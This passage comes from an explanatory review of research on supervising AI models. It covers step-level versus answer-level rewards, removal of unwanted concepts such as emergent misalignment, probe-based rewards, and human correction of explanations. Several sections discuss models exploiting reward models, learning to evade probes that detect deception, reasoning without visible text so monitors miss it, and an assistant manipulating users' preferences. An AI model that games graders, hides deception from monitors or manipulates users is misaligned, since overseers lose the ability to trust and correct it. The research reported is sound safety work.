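For each of 500 test problems, each reward model then selected one of 1,860 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The PRM selected a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time and the ORM 72.4%. On recent exam questions in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, the PRM did so 72.9% of the time and the ORM 63.8%.

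The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on identical ones, with the large PRM labelling them in place of humans. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on answer labels at every size of training set, from one solution per problem to 200. Part of the gap arose because an answer key marks a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. When the large PRM judged whole solutions in place of the answer key, the resulting ORM improved but still did worse than the small PRM, so knowing where the mistake was helped in itself.

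Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to scale. In their data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of answer labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them.

They also tried to get more out of each label. Since the extra information is all in wrong solutions, they mostly showed labellers *convincing wrong answers*, which are solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached the wrong answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a simulation, again with the large PRM as labeller, a training set made up mainly of such solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as a random one. If this holds for human labellers, 800,000 well-chosen labels are as useful as about 2.1 million random ones. The estimate comes from the slopes of fitted lines, and the largest training set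 fell slightly below its line. Corrections were most useful where the PRM was confidently wrong, and checking final answers against the answer key identified those cases without human help.

### Step labels against answer labels

Training the ORM took one answer for each of 12,000 problems, all supplied with the data set. Training the PRM took about 67 step labels for each of those answers and produced a gain of 5.8 percentage points. Neither study reports how long the labelling took, but at ten seconds a step, 800,000 labels would take about 2,200 hours.

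The number of annotations also depends on how people give them. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, people marked only the first mistake in each solution. In OpenAI's data, they labeled steps one by one, which took about 11 labels per solution on average. Both methods require reading everything up to the mistake.

This comparison changes when there is no answer key. Lightman and colleagues point out that deciding whether a solution is right then amounts to looking for its first mistake. Marking that mistake once it is found takes almost no further effort. Step labels therefore take much more work than checking answers with a program, but little more than having a person judge the whole solution.

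### Recovering step rewards from totals

A common argument for step labels is that a learner can't tell from a final result which step was responsible. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that in principle it often can. In their model, a task has H steps, and taking action a in situation s earns a reward r(s, a). Process supervision reveals each reward, and outcome supervision reveals only their sum R. From recorded attempts with known totals, the learner finds the step rewards that fit best:

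r̂ = the r that minimizes Σ over attempts (Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ) − R)²

The learner then treats its estimates of the step rewards as if someone had supplied them. Suppose a task has two steps, with options A1 and A2 for one and B1 and B2 for the other. The total rewards are 1.0 for A1 with B1, 0.6 for A1 with B2, and 0.7 for A2 with B1. The learner can calculate that A1 beats A2 by 0.3 and B1 beats B2 by 0.4, although it was never given the reward for either step. The totals don't determine how the 1.0 divides between A1 and B1, but the learner can choose the best options without that split.

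This works because the same option appears in different combinations. The general theorem expresses this condition as *coverage*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of any way of acting, π, is at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(K/δ) / n)

where n is the number of recorded attempts and K the number of reward functions under consideration. C is the coverage ratio, which compares how often π takes an action in a given situation with how often the recorded attempts do, at the point where the ratio is largest. For a fixed C, the number of attempts that the bound requires grows with H³, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight. Learning from step rewards also depends on C, so outcome supervision is statistically no harder "up to polynomial factors". The theorem rules out an exponential disadvantage but allows a considerable one.

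The coverage condition is hard to meet for written reasoning. Suppose that at each of ten steps, π always takes a good option that the recorded attempts take only half the time. If the step number alone describes the situation, C is 2. If the situation includes all the text so far, as it does for a language model, only one in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts contains the whole sequence, and C is 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of entire solutions. Their equivalence still holds, but both guarantees it compares are weak.

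The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. If sound reasoning counts, an answer key doesn't measure that sum, because it gives full marks to the solution with two days in a day. If only the final answer counts, every earlier step has a reward of zero, so the step rewards contain no more information than the answer. Human labels on the reasoning do contain more, but the theorem doesn't cover their value.

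In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to learners that make their own attempts. With good coverage, their bound for outcome rewards is within a factor of about H of the bound for step rewards. But they also construct two-step problems, with rewards that depend on d hidden numbers, where a learner that sees both step rewards needs attempts roughly proportional to d², while one that sees only the total needs exponentially many in d. The step rewards follow a simple pattern that is not visible in the total.

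A learner therefore doesn't generally need step labels just to work out which step earned the reward. The labels can still be worth collecting when bad reasoning can reach a right answer, when nobody has an answer key, or when good solutions are so rare in the data that total rewards provide little information about individual steps.

### Why training moved to checkable answers

Since 2025, developers have done much of their training of reasoning models on problems whose final answers a program can check. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as easy to obtain and scalable but sparse, and rewards for individual steps as more informative but harder to collect and easier to exploit.

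The saving in human work is especially large in reinforcement learning, where a model keeps producing new solutions. One answer key can be used to grade all of them, whereas a person grading steps has to work through each one. A PRM avoids this by generalizing from earlier labels, but it makes mistakes, and training a model to score well can reward text that exploits them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this can raise scores without improving the reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that learned step graders bring back a weakness that checkable answers had removed.

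The early experiments give only limited evidence on this point. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the ORM was easier to fool. On the easiest fifth of the problems, its accuracy fell slightly with more solutions to choose from, while the PRM's did not. But they used the reward models only to choose solutions, which puts less pressure on a grader than training does. Uesato and colleagues trained models against both. Starting from written solutions, they got 12.9% wrong answers with the PRM and 12.7% with the ORM, so the human step labels gave no advantage there either.

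Some systems grade both the reasoning and the final result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for programming tasks that rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct, so persuasive text gets no reward when the program doesn't work.

### Step labels without human graders

Software can also derive step labels from the answer key. The standard method, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* traces to the Math-Shepherd system, has a language model finish a partial solution several times. The label for the latest step is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses eight continuations per step, so six right answers would give a label of 0.75.

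Labelling 800,000 steps this way would take 6.4 million continuations, but a person would only have to supply one answer per problem, as in output feedback. The computer converts those answers into step labels.

These labels measure whether a particular model can still reach the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A strong model might correct the error in 5x = 6x − 7 and reach the answer, so the bad step would get a good label. A weak model might fail after a good step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues the solution. Its method for correcting such labels improved F1 for detecting right and wrong steps by up to 27 points. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* finds that automatic labels can still be worse than those from people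 or language-model judges, although filtering out labels on which different methods disagree helps.

Using the chance of success as a reward can also favour the worse of two solutions. Suppose a model's expected score is 0.5 before it starts. In the first solution, the score stays at 0.5 after one step and rises to 1.0 after the next. In the second, it rises to 0.9 after one step and stays there. Adding up the expected scores after each step gives the first solution 1.5 and the second 1.8, even though the first ends with the higher score. Adding up the changes gives 0.5 and 0.4, which ranks them correctly. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change, known as the *advantage*, leads to the same best way of acting as the original reward, while rewarding the expected score itself can fail to.

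*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also scores each step by the change it produces, but without generating continuations. It measures how much the step raises the model's probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. This reduced the time and computation for labelling by more than 80%. It requires as much human work as using continuations, because both methods need only the answer.

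Automatic grading has been less successful on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing process reward models often failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models simply prompted to criticize each step. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic alone can show whether a step is right. When a model answers questions from retrieved documents, a grader also has to check whether the passages support each step.

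*SCI-PRM* (2026) extends automatic labels to scientific problems. Its software first runs any tool that a step calls, such as a web search, then accepts the step only if enough continuations reach the known answer. Because the method requires a known answer, it saves the most human work where outcome supervision was already easy. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* needs no step labels, because a program checks each step against a declaration of what kind of input and output it should have. However, someone has to write those declarations, and a step that matches its declaration can still be a poor choice.

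### Training on reasoning or only reading it

Grading written steps is most useful if the answer depends on them. Uesato and colleagues caution that the text doesn't necessarily represent the computation inside the network. Penalizing what a model writes can change the writing without changing the behaviour, much as a penalty on one kind of attribution map can improve only the map. When a model writes no steps, a person can grade only its answer, and the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's estimate that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

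Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on reasoning text at all. Lightman and colleagues favour it because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of using the result as a stand-in for good behaviour. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggests that the method may make models both more capable and better aligned, if the results extend beyond mathematics. Uesato and colleagues add that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to manipulate them into preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, later changes in their preferences don't increase the reward for that action.

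In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) value a model's written reasoning mainly because reading it can reveal an intention to misbehave. They consider this way of monitoring models imperfect and fragile, and recommend that developers weigh how their decisions affect it. On this view, a developer who rewards reasoning for looking acceptable risks losing evidence of such intentions.

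The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of text. In the experiments that support training, raters judged whether a line of mathematics was correct, which is a much narrower judgement than whether a model's plans are acceptable. A developer could grade the algebra and leave the rest of the reasoning out of training, as Ferreira and colleagues left out some of their explanation methods. It is an open question whether the ungraded text would then stay informative, because the raters checked whether the steps were correct, not whether the model's answer depended on them.

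## Removing unwanted concepts inside a language model

Reading a model's written steps shows what its answer depends on only if the model used them. Some researchers therefore leave the text alone and correct the computation behind it. At every layer, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and many concepts correspond to a *direction* in that list, a fixed pattern in which some numbers rise and others fall as the concept becomes more prominent. If v is the pattern for "female", scaled to length 1, then h · v measures how strongly the activity h expresses it. A program can erase the concept, as far as v captures it, by replacing h with

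h − (h · v) v

Fel and colleagues found their direction for "chest drain" by comparing x-rays with and without a drain, so someone first had to suspect that the drain affected the model. A *sparse autoencoder* can be used to find candidate directions without choosing a concept in advance, but a person then has to work out what they mean.

### A list of features to read

The individual numbers, or neurons, are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activity x as a sum of *features*:

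x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training makes ε small but also penalizes the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at once. To find out what a feature represents, a person reads the passages in which it is most active.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each list of numbers describing the model's activity has 512 entries, and each autoencoder had 32,768 features, 64 times as many. Crowdworkers found these features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. But ε, the part of the activity that the features don't capture, still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation, and a person who reads only the features can't see what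 that part contains.

### Sixty-seven judgements about nurses and professors

Nobody can read tens of thousands of features for every layer. Marks and colleagues' correction procedure, SHIFT, first narrows them down to the ones a particular classifier uses:

1. The program estimates how much the classifier's loss on its training data would change if each feature were zero, and keeps the features with large effects.
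2. A person looks at the passages in which each of these features is most active and the words it makes more or less likely, then judges whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, the classifier trains further on the same data, with those features still missing.

The test of SHIFT used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted every label as well as occupation did. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. In the table, "gender" is the share of answers that match the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women), so 50% is ideal.

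| Classifier | Occupation | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first step left 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. Removing these 55 did at least as well as removing the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data. Further training on the original, ambiguous labels then brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced labels, without restoring its reliance on gender.

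The 67 yes-or-no judgements replaced all the labels for male nurses and female professors. It is less clear whether they saved time, because judging a feature means reading several passages, while labelling a biography means reading only one. Marks and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with a classifier given 67 extra biographies. The judges also knew that gender was the shortcut, because they had built it into the data. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how well someone without it would do.

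The advantage is clearer when nobody has, or thinks to look for, biographies that break the pattern. The procedure used no labelled data beyond the ambiguous set. It did need autoencoders, which take a lot of computation to train but only have to be trained once per model.

### Muting features or adding labels

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) compares feature removal with small sets of extra labels in image networks. In its method, a person marks which images in a small set contain the shortcut. The program then finds the 1% of features that correlate most with those marks and sets them to zero, without anyone interpreting the features.

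The two alternatives used images labelled for both class and shortcut. One retrains only the last layer of the network, and the other trains on equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of class and shortcut. These are the worst-group accuracies with 25 and with 200 labelled images per group:

| Images and network | No correction | Muting (25 / 200) | Last layer retrained (25 / 200) | Equal groups (25 / 200) |
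|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% / 74.8% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 27.7% / 58.1% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% / 58.9% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 45.2% / 66.5% |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% / 83.6% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 59.0% / 76.2% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% / 50.3% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 53.1% / 72.1% |

In the first row, muting with 100 images in total did slightly better than retraining the last layer with 800. In the last row, extra labels did better at every set size. On skin lesions with AlexNet, muting did better by almost six points with 25 images per group and by one point with 50, but extra labels did better from 100 onward. How much labeling muting avoids therefore depends heavily on whether a network's features separate the shortcut from everything else. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that a few features clearly encoded the shortcut in the first row,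 which would explain why more images made no difference.

Muting also worked with images from only one class. ResNet50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.3% with 25 benign lesions with a coloured bandage beside them and 25 without, even though the worst group was malignant lesions with a bandage. This affects the cost of labelling, since judging a lesion takes a specialist but anyone can see a bandage. Unlike many pixel penalties, muting needs little tuning, because accuracy stayed about the same over a wide range of muting percentages.

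### Learning a task without an unwanted concept

SHIFT and muting change a classifier that already has a fault, whereas *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to stop a language model from acquiring one. Its main test was on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, after fine-tuning on code with security holes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, and GPT-4.1 to about 50%.

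The method erases chosen directions from the model's activity during fine-tuning. To erase the direction of a unit vector v, it replaces the activity h with h − (h · v)v. Strengthening an erased direction can't reduce the loss, so training doesn't favor it. After fine-tuning, the erasing stops and the model runs normally. The directions come from either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activity varies most.

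*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that erasing a generally malicious persona reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The paper's explanation is that adopting the persona is an easy way to fit examples of insecure code, and that erasing it leaves the model to learn only the code.

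A model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would also avoid emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes checking whether a protected model still learns the narrow task and whether it can still learn harmless, unrelated ones. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a related method, which penalizes the strengthening of a few features that control the misaligned behaviour. Across six fine-tuning tasks, the method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without lowering performance on the narrow tasks. The same features worked for all six.

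The protection weakened with prolonged fine-tuning, and misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. Fel and colleagues similarly saw a penalized concept move to another part of a network. The interpretability company Goodfire describes a similar problem in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. If the training data require a concept, a model will learn another way to express it after the original direction is removed.

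In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, proposes an explanation of when such methods work. Training favours whichever solution is easiest to learn. A correction therefore has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by getting around it. If the model can also do well by learning something acceptable, the correction only has to make the unwanted solution harder to learn than the acceptable one. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, and the biographies contained enough information to predict occupation without using gender. No penalty worked on Schramowski and colleagues' colour images of leaves, which may have lacked such an alternative.

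### Would different training have been enough?

Developers have easier ways to deal with emergent misalignment. One is to fine-tune the model briefly on a small number of good examples, which *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes as an earlier remedy for models that are already misaligned. This is output feedback, so someone has to supply the examples.

Another method, stopping fine-tuning early, needs no annotation of either kind. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that it could prevent the problem when the model learned its task before it began to misbehave elsewhere. This worked for insecure code but failed for bad medical advice, where misalignment appeared early, as the model learned the task. A lower learning rate may help in such cases, but they are also where removing a concept would be most useful.

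The simplest remedy for insecure code is to leave it out of the training data, but the experiments use it as a stand-in for data that developers want to keep even though they also teach something unwanted. For such data, the two kinds of correction can be combined. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes a method for measuring how far training examples push a model along an unwanted direction, so developers can screen them before training. With this method, a person identifies one concept, and software applies that decision to the whole data set.

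None of these studies compares the two approaches using equal amounts of human time. For emergent misalignment, early stopping is a hard baseline to beat because it takes almost no human time.

### Rewards from a model's own activity

A developer can also use internal features to score what a model writes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) did this to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. They used *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate, for example, the probability that a claim is false.

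Gemma answered questions about subjects such as biology, law and history to provide training data for the probes. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and labelled each factual claim as supported or not. One probe learned to find claims and another to recognize false ones. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, trained on more of Gemini's judgements, scored the retractions and corrections. The score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, was the reward in reinforcement learning.

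The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Ten percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The remaining 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Without training on the new reward, the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced false claims by about 31%, so roughly half of the benefit didn't depend on that training.

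Gemma achieved this without giving vaguer answers. When no corrections were inserted, it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Across ten standard benchmarks, its largest drop was two points, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. However, Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the final results, so any consistent errors in its judgements could affect both. Prasad and colleagues audited those judgements by hand to reduce this risk.

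Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini judge each correction would have cost about $344,000. The probes also picked better corrections than Gemma did when it graded its own work. With 256 candidates to choose from, their success rate was almost 15 percentage points higher. Gemma's internal activity thus contained information about which corrections were good that was missing from its grades.

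The alternative to the probes was another AI model, so they reduced computation by a factor of about 90 rather than saving human effort. The reward is also closer to output feedback than to SHIFT, because the probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts on finished claims and corrections. If people had supplied those verdicts, probes would have let developers reuse each one many times, but the verdicts would still have been on outputs.

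### Does training on a readout spoil it?

Goodfire argues that developers should go much further and choose what a model learns from each example. Suppose a model trains on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate. Its weights will change in ways that improve its mathematics and in ways that make it talk like a pirate. If an autoencoder can separate these changes, a person could say "stop talking like a pirate" and software could discard the changes that cause it. That instruction would carry far more information than a score for the whole text. Goodfire admits that a developer could also solve this example by writing the same solutions in plain English. Its argument for internal methods is strongest when nobody can anticipate what else a model will learn from the data.

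Critics object that internal signals are more valuable as an independent check than as a training target. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may stop deceiving, or it may continue in a way the probe misses. The post *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the general worry that optimizing against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. A commenter on Nanda's post adds that a developer who trains on behaviour can still inspect the reasoning text and the internal activity behind it, but one who trains on the internal activity has nothing deeper to inspect. Training on written reasoning raises the same concern, although it leaves the internal activity to inspect.

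Both sides, including Goodfire, accept that the crudest method, training on gradients passed through a probe, fails because the model learns to fool the probe. Prasad and colleagues instead ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model and used only the probes' scores. After training, the probes worked equally well for choosing corrections whether they ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites another study in which a probe stayed largely reliable after its score was used as a training signal, as long as no gradient passed through the probe.

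This is encouraging, but limited to certain probes and amounts of training. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization might change their result. *Honesty Is a Race* also cites work in which researchers refitted probes after reinforcement learning. A refitted probe for one kind of cheating in code was still accurate, but refitted probes for deception in general did much worse.

Probes can also fail when nobody has trained against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes fitted only on contexts where the model was honest could rank true and false statements almost exactly backwards once it was deceptive. In the same tests, probes fitted on both honest and deceptive contexts separated true from false statements perfectly, so the information was still there and the original probes had learned the wrong signal. A probe therefore isn't trustworthy just because the model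 wasn't trained against it, and if a probe fails after training, that doesn't prove the model has learned to hide something.

Nanda thinks experiments should settle the question. He considers a frozen probe less risky than one that developers keep refitting during training, because refitting pushes the model towards activity that no probe can read. He also expects less damage when the model receives only a score as a reward, rather than a gradient from the probe. One commenter expects the reverse, because a gradient would teach the model to defeat one particular probe, while a reward would teach it to evade many. Another fears that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone first shows that it hides bad behaviour.

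Goodfire suggests training with some interpretability tools and testing with others, as Ferreira and colleagues did with explanation methods. Faster tools would run throughout training, and slower, more thorough ones would examine the finished model. But Goodfire notes that many current tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so if one tool misses an unwanted concept, the others might miss it for the same reason.

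### How far people can read the features

All of this depends on people understanding what the tools find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that people have to interpret the output of sparse autoencoders, and presents a method that translates a model's activity into ordinary text. A person correcting a concept could then read a description instead of interpreting a set of example passages, which might save much of the time that SHIFT requires. But a model would write the description, so someone would have to check that it accurately described the activity.

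Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, which has proved difficult. The team now focuses on safety work that can help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of such behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

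Anthropic shifted partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes checking their internal activity more important. Tools that translate this activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

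## How well people correct explanations

Even if a tool described a model's concepts perfectly, a person would still have to judge them, and most experiments on reducing human effort assume the person makes no mistakes. Teso and Kersting state this assumption. Their simulated users find every irrelevant feature that an explanation highlights and never object to a relevant one. Real people take time, overlook things and sometimes change an explanation that was right. Fewer studies have tested real people, and several of those never trained a model on the corrections.

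### Timing words and highlighted phrases

Raghavan and colleagues asked six graduate students and two employees of a technology company to judge whether individual words, each shown on its own, would help to separate topics. The participants found 65% of the 20 most useful words for each topic, and 58% of the words they chose were among those 20. For a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, the figures were 38% and 35%. The participants took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word or short phrase and 14.3 seconds to judge a document.

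The five-to-one ratio overstates the saving, because the learning program asks about up to ten words for each document. Ten words take 28 seconds, so a round with word feedback takes about three times as long as labelling a document alone. Raghavan and colleagues replayed the participants' word judgements in simulated training. The table gives the resulting F1 scores, with the time that each amount of work would have taken at the average speeds:

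| Topic | 7 documents (100 s) | 7 documents and word feedback (up to 241 s) | 22 documents (315 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

On the first four topics, word feedback clearly helped, but someone who spent a little longer labelling more documents would have done slightly better. On the hurricane topic, labels alone nearly failed because few documents in that large news collection concern the storm, while the word "Mitch" is almost enough to identify the topic. The times for word feedback are probably too high, since people could judge words faster in a list, and most of the useful words appeared within the first ten rounds.

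Zaidan and colleagues timed two paid students and two of the researchers as they labelled the film reviews, with and without highlighting. The times are in seconds per kilobyte of text, or roughly 1,000 characters:

| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio | Highlights per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15 | 24 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Student 2 | 7 | 30 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| Researcher 1 | 9 | 17 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
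| Researcher 2 | 25 | 61 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Highlighting adds little work for someone who already looks for evidence while reading, but a lot for someone who labels reviews at a glance, as the second student apparently did.

These ratios make it possible to compare highlighting with plain labeling by the time each takes. With 800 reviews, half of them highlighted, the classifier reached 89.2%. With 1,600 reviews and no highlights, it reached 88.5%. If highlighting doubles the time per review, the first set takes as long as 1,200 plain labels, a quarter less time than the second. The saving disappears at a ratio of 3, so three of the four annotators would have saved time. However, a single researcher made the highlights in this experiment, and the study doesn't report how long that researcher took. The two accuracies also differ by only one or two of the 200 test reviews. Highlighting the second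 half of the 800 reviews added just 0.1 points, so much of the saving comes from highlighting only the first half.

### Noticing a wrong explanation

People have to notice that an explanation is wrong before they can correct it. Teso and Kersting gave 17 students a questionnaire about a program learning to classify black-and-white images of 3 × 3 pixels. The students knew the right rule, that both top corners had to be white. They saw three training sessions with the same images and the same predictions, which were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. One session had no explanations, one had explanations that highlighted the two corners from the fourth round on, and one had explanations that never did.

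Without explanations, six students (35%) believed that the program had learned the right rule. Eleven (65%) believed it when they saw explanations that became correct, and two (12%) when they saw explanations that stayed wrong. The wrong explanations also reduced the share who thought that the program classified images correctly, from 65% to 29%, although its answers were the same. Their doubt was reasonable, since a program with the wrong rule will fail on other images.

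The questionnaire measured trust, and the students made no corrections, so the result doesn't show how well they would have marked the wrong pixels. The task was also unusually easy, with nine pixels and a rule they already knew.

### Moving a model's boxes

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) measured people's corrections directly in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with one face and a box. The box supposedly marked the part of the image that had led a model to detect a face, but the model was fictitious. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face, and they couldn't change its size.

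The researchers looked for *order effects*, which occur when the sequence of right and wrong explanations changes how people respond to them. In the first experiment, 359 people went through one session of 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were exactly right overall. The share of right boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the model had learned from feedback in between. The share of right boxes in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was the same for everyone.

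The order made little difference. On average, participants' boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face in every group in the first experiment, and 78% in the second session of the other. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness didn't differ significantly between groups in either experiment. The one effect that Pesenti and colleagues could clearly interpret was that people who had met many errors early stayed closer to their own judgement when a hard image had a wrong box. Their boxes overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. The effect appeared only within a session, so people may judge a model afresh when they hear that it has changed.

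The difficulty of the image mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face on easy images and 62% on hard ones.

Participants also made many correct boxes worse. In the first experiment, the right boxes would have covered the whole face if left alone, and the wrong ones about an eighth of it on average. After participants responded, the boxes that had been right covered 80% of the face on average, and those that had been wrong covered 69%. Average coverage over all the boxes rose from 65% to 76%, but it would have reached about 88% if people had left the right boxes alone. If people responded the same way to a better model, their corrections would lower average coverage once more than about three quarters of its boxes were right. On the easy images, the threshold would be about 90%.

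The blur and the time limit made mistakes more likely than in careful work, but everyone knows what a face is and that the box belongs on it. A radiologist looking at an attribution map has the harder job of deciding whether a highlighted region is a legitimate reason at all. The effect of a misplaced mark also depends on the training method, as the earlier tests with incomplete and arbitrary masks showed.

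### Trust after correcting mistakes

The box task came from *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). In the study, 153 people reviewed 90 clear photographs with boxes around the faces, and 18 of the photographs had an error in the boxes. Some participants corrected the boxes and believed the system would learn from their corrections. The others only said whether each result was right.

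People who made corrections trusted the system less and rated it as less accurate than people who didn't. This happened whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. Both groups saw the same errors, so the difference can't be due to the quality of the system. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember an error better after spending time repairing it.

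*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, by the same researchers, tested the effect of correcting the system separately from the effect of believing that it was learning. The first experiment had 107 participants, including two groups whose data came from the earlier study. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. Participants who redrew boxes took a more negative view of how the system had changed over time than those who gave only a yes or no. But the two groups did not differ significantly in trust, and the difference in estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). The loss of trust is therefore less certain than the earlier study suggested.

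Two more experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. One group replaced words in the list with better ones. This did not significantly affect people's trust in the program, their estimates of its accuracy or how relevant they found its words. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing words feels like sharing how one thinks, while moving a box feels like cleaning up after a mistake. The two tasks differ in other ways, so this remains a hypothesis.

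People judged progress poorly in both tasks. Accuracy stayed at 80% throughout, but participants thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better. Someone who relies on such impressions to decide when to stop correcting could easily stop too early or continue without benefit. A small set of labelled test cases would be a better guide. The four experiments report only how long whole sessions took, between 11 and 24 minutes on average, so they don't show how much time a correction adds.

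### Explanations that mislead the annotator

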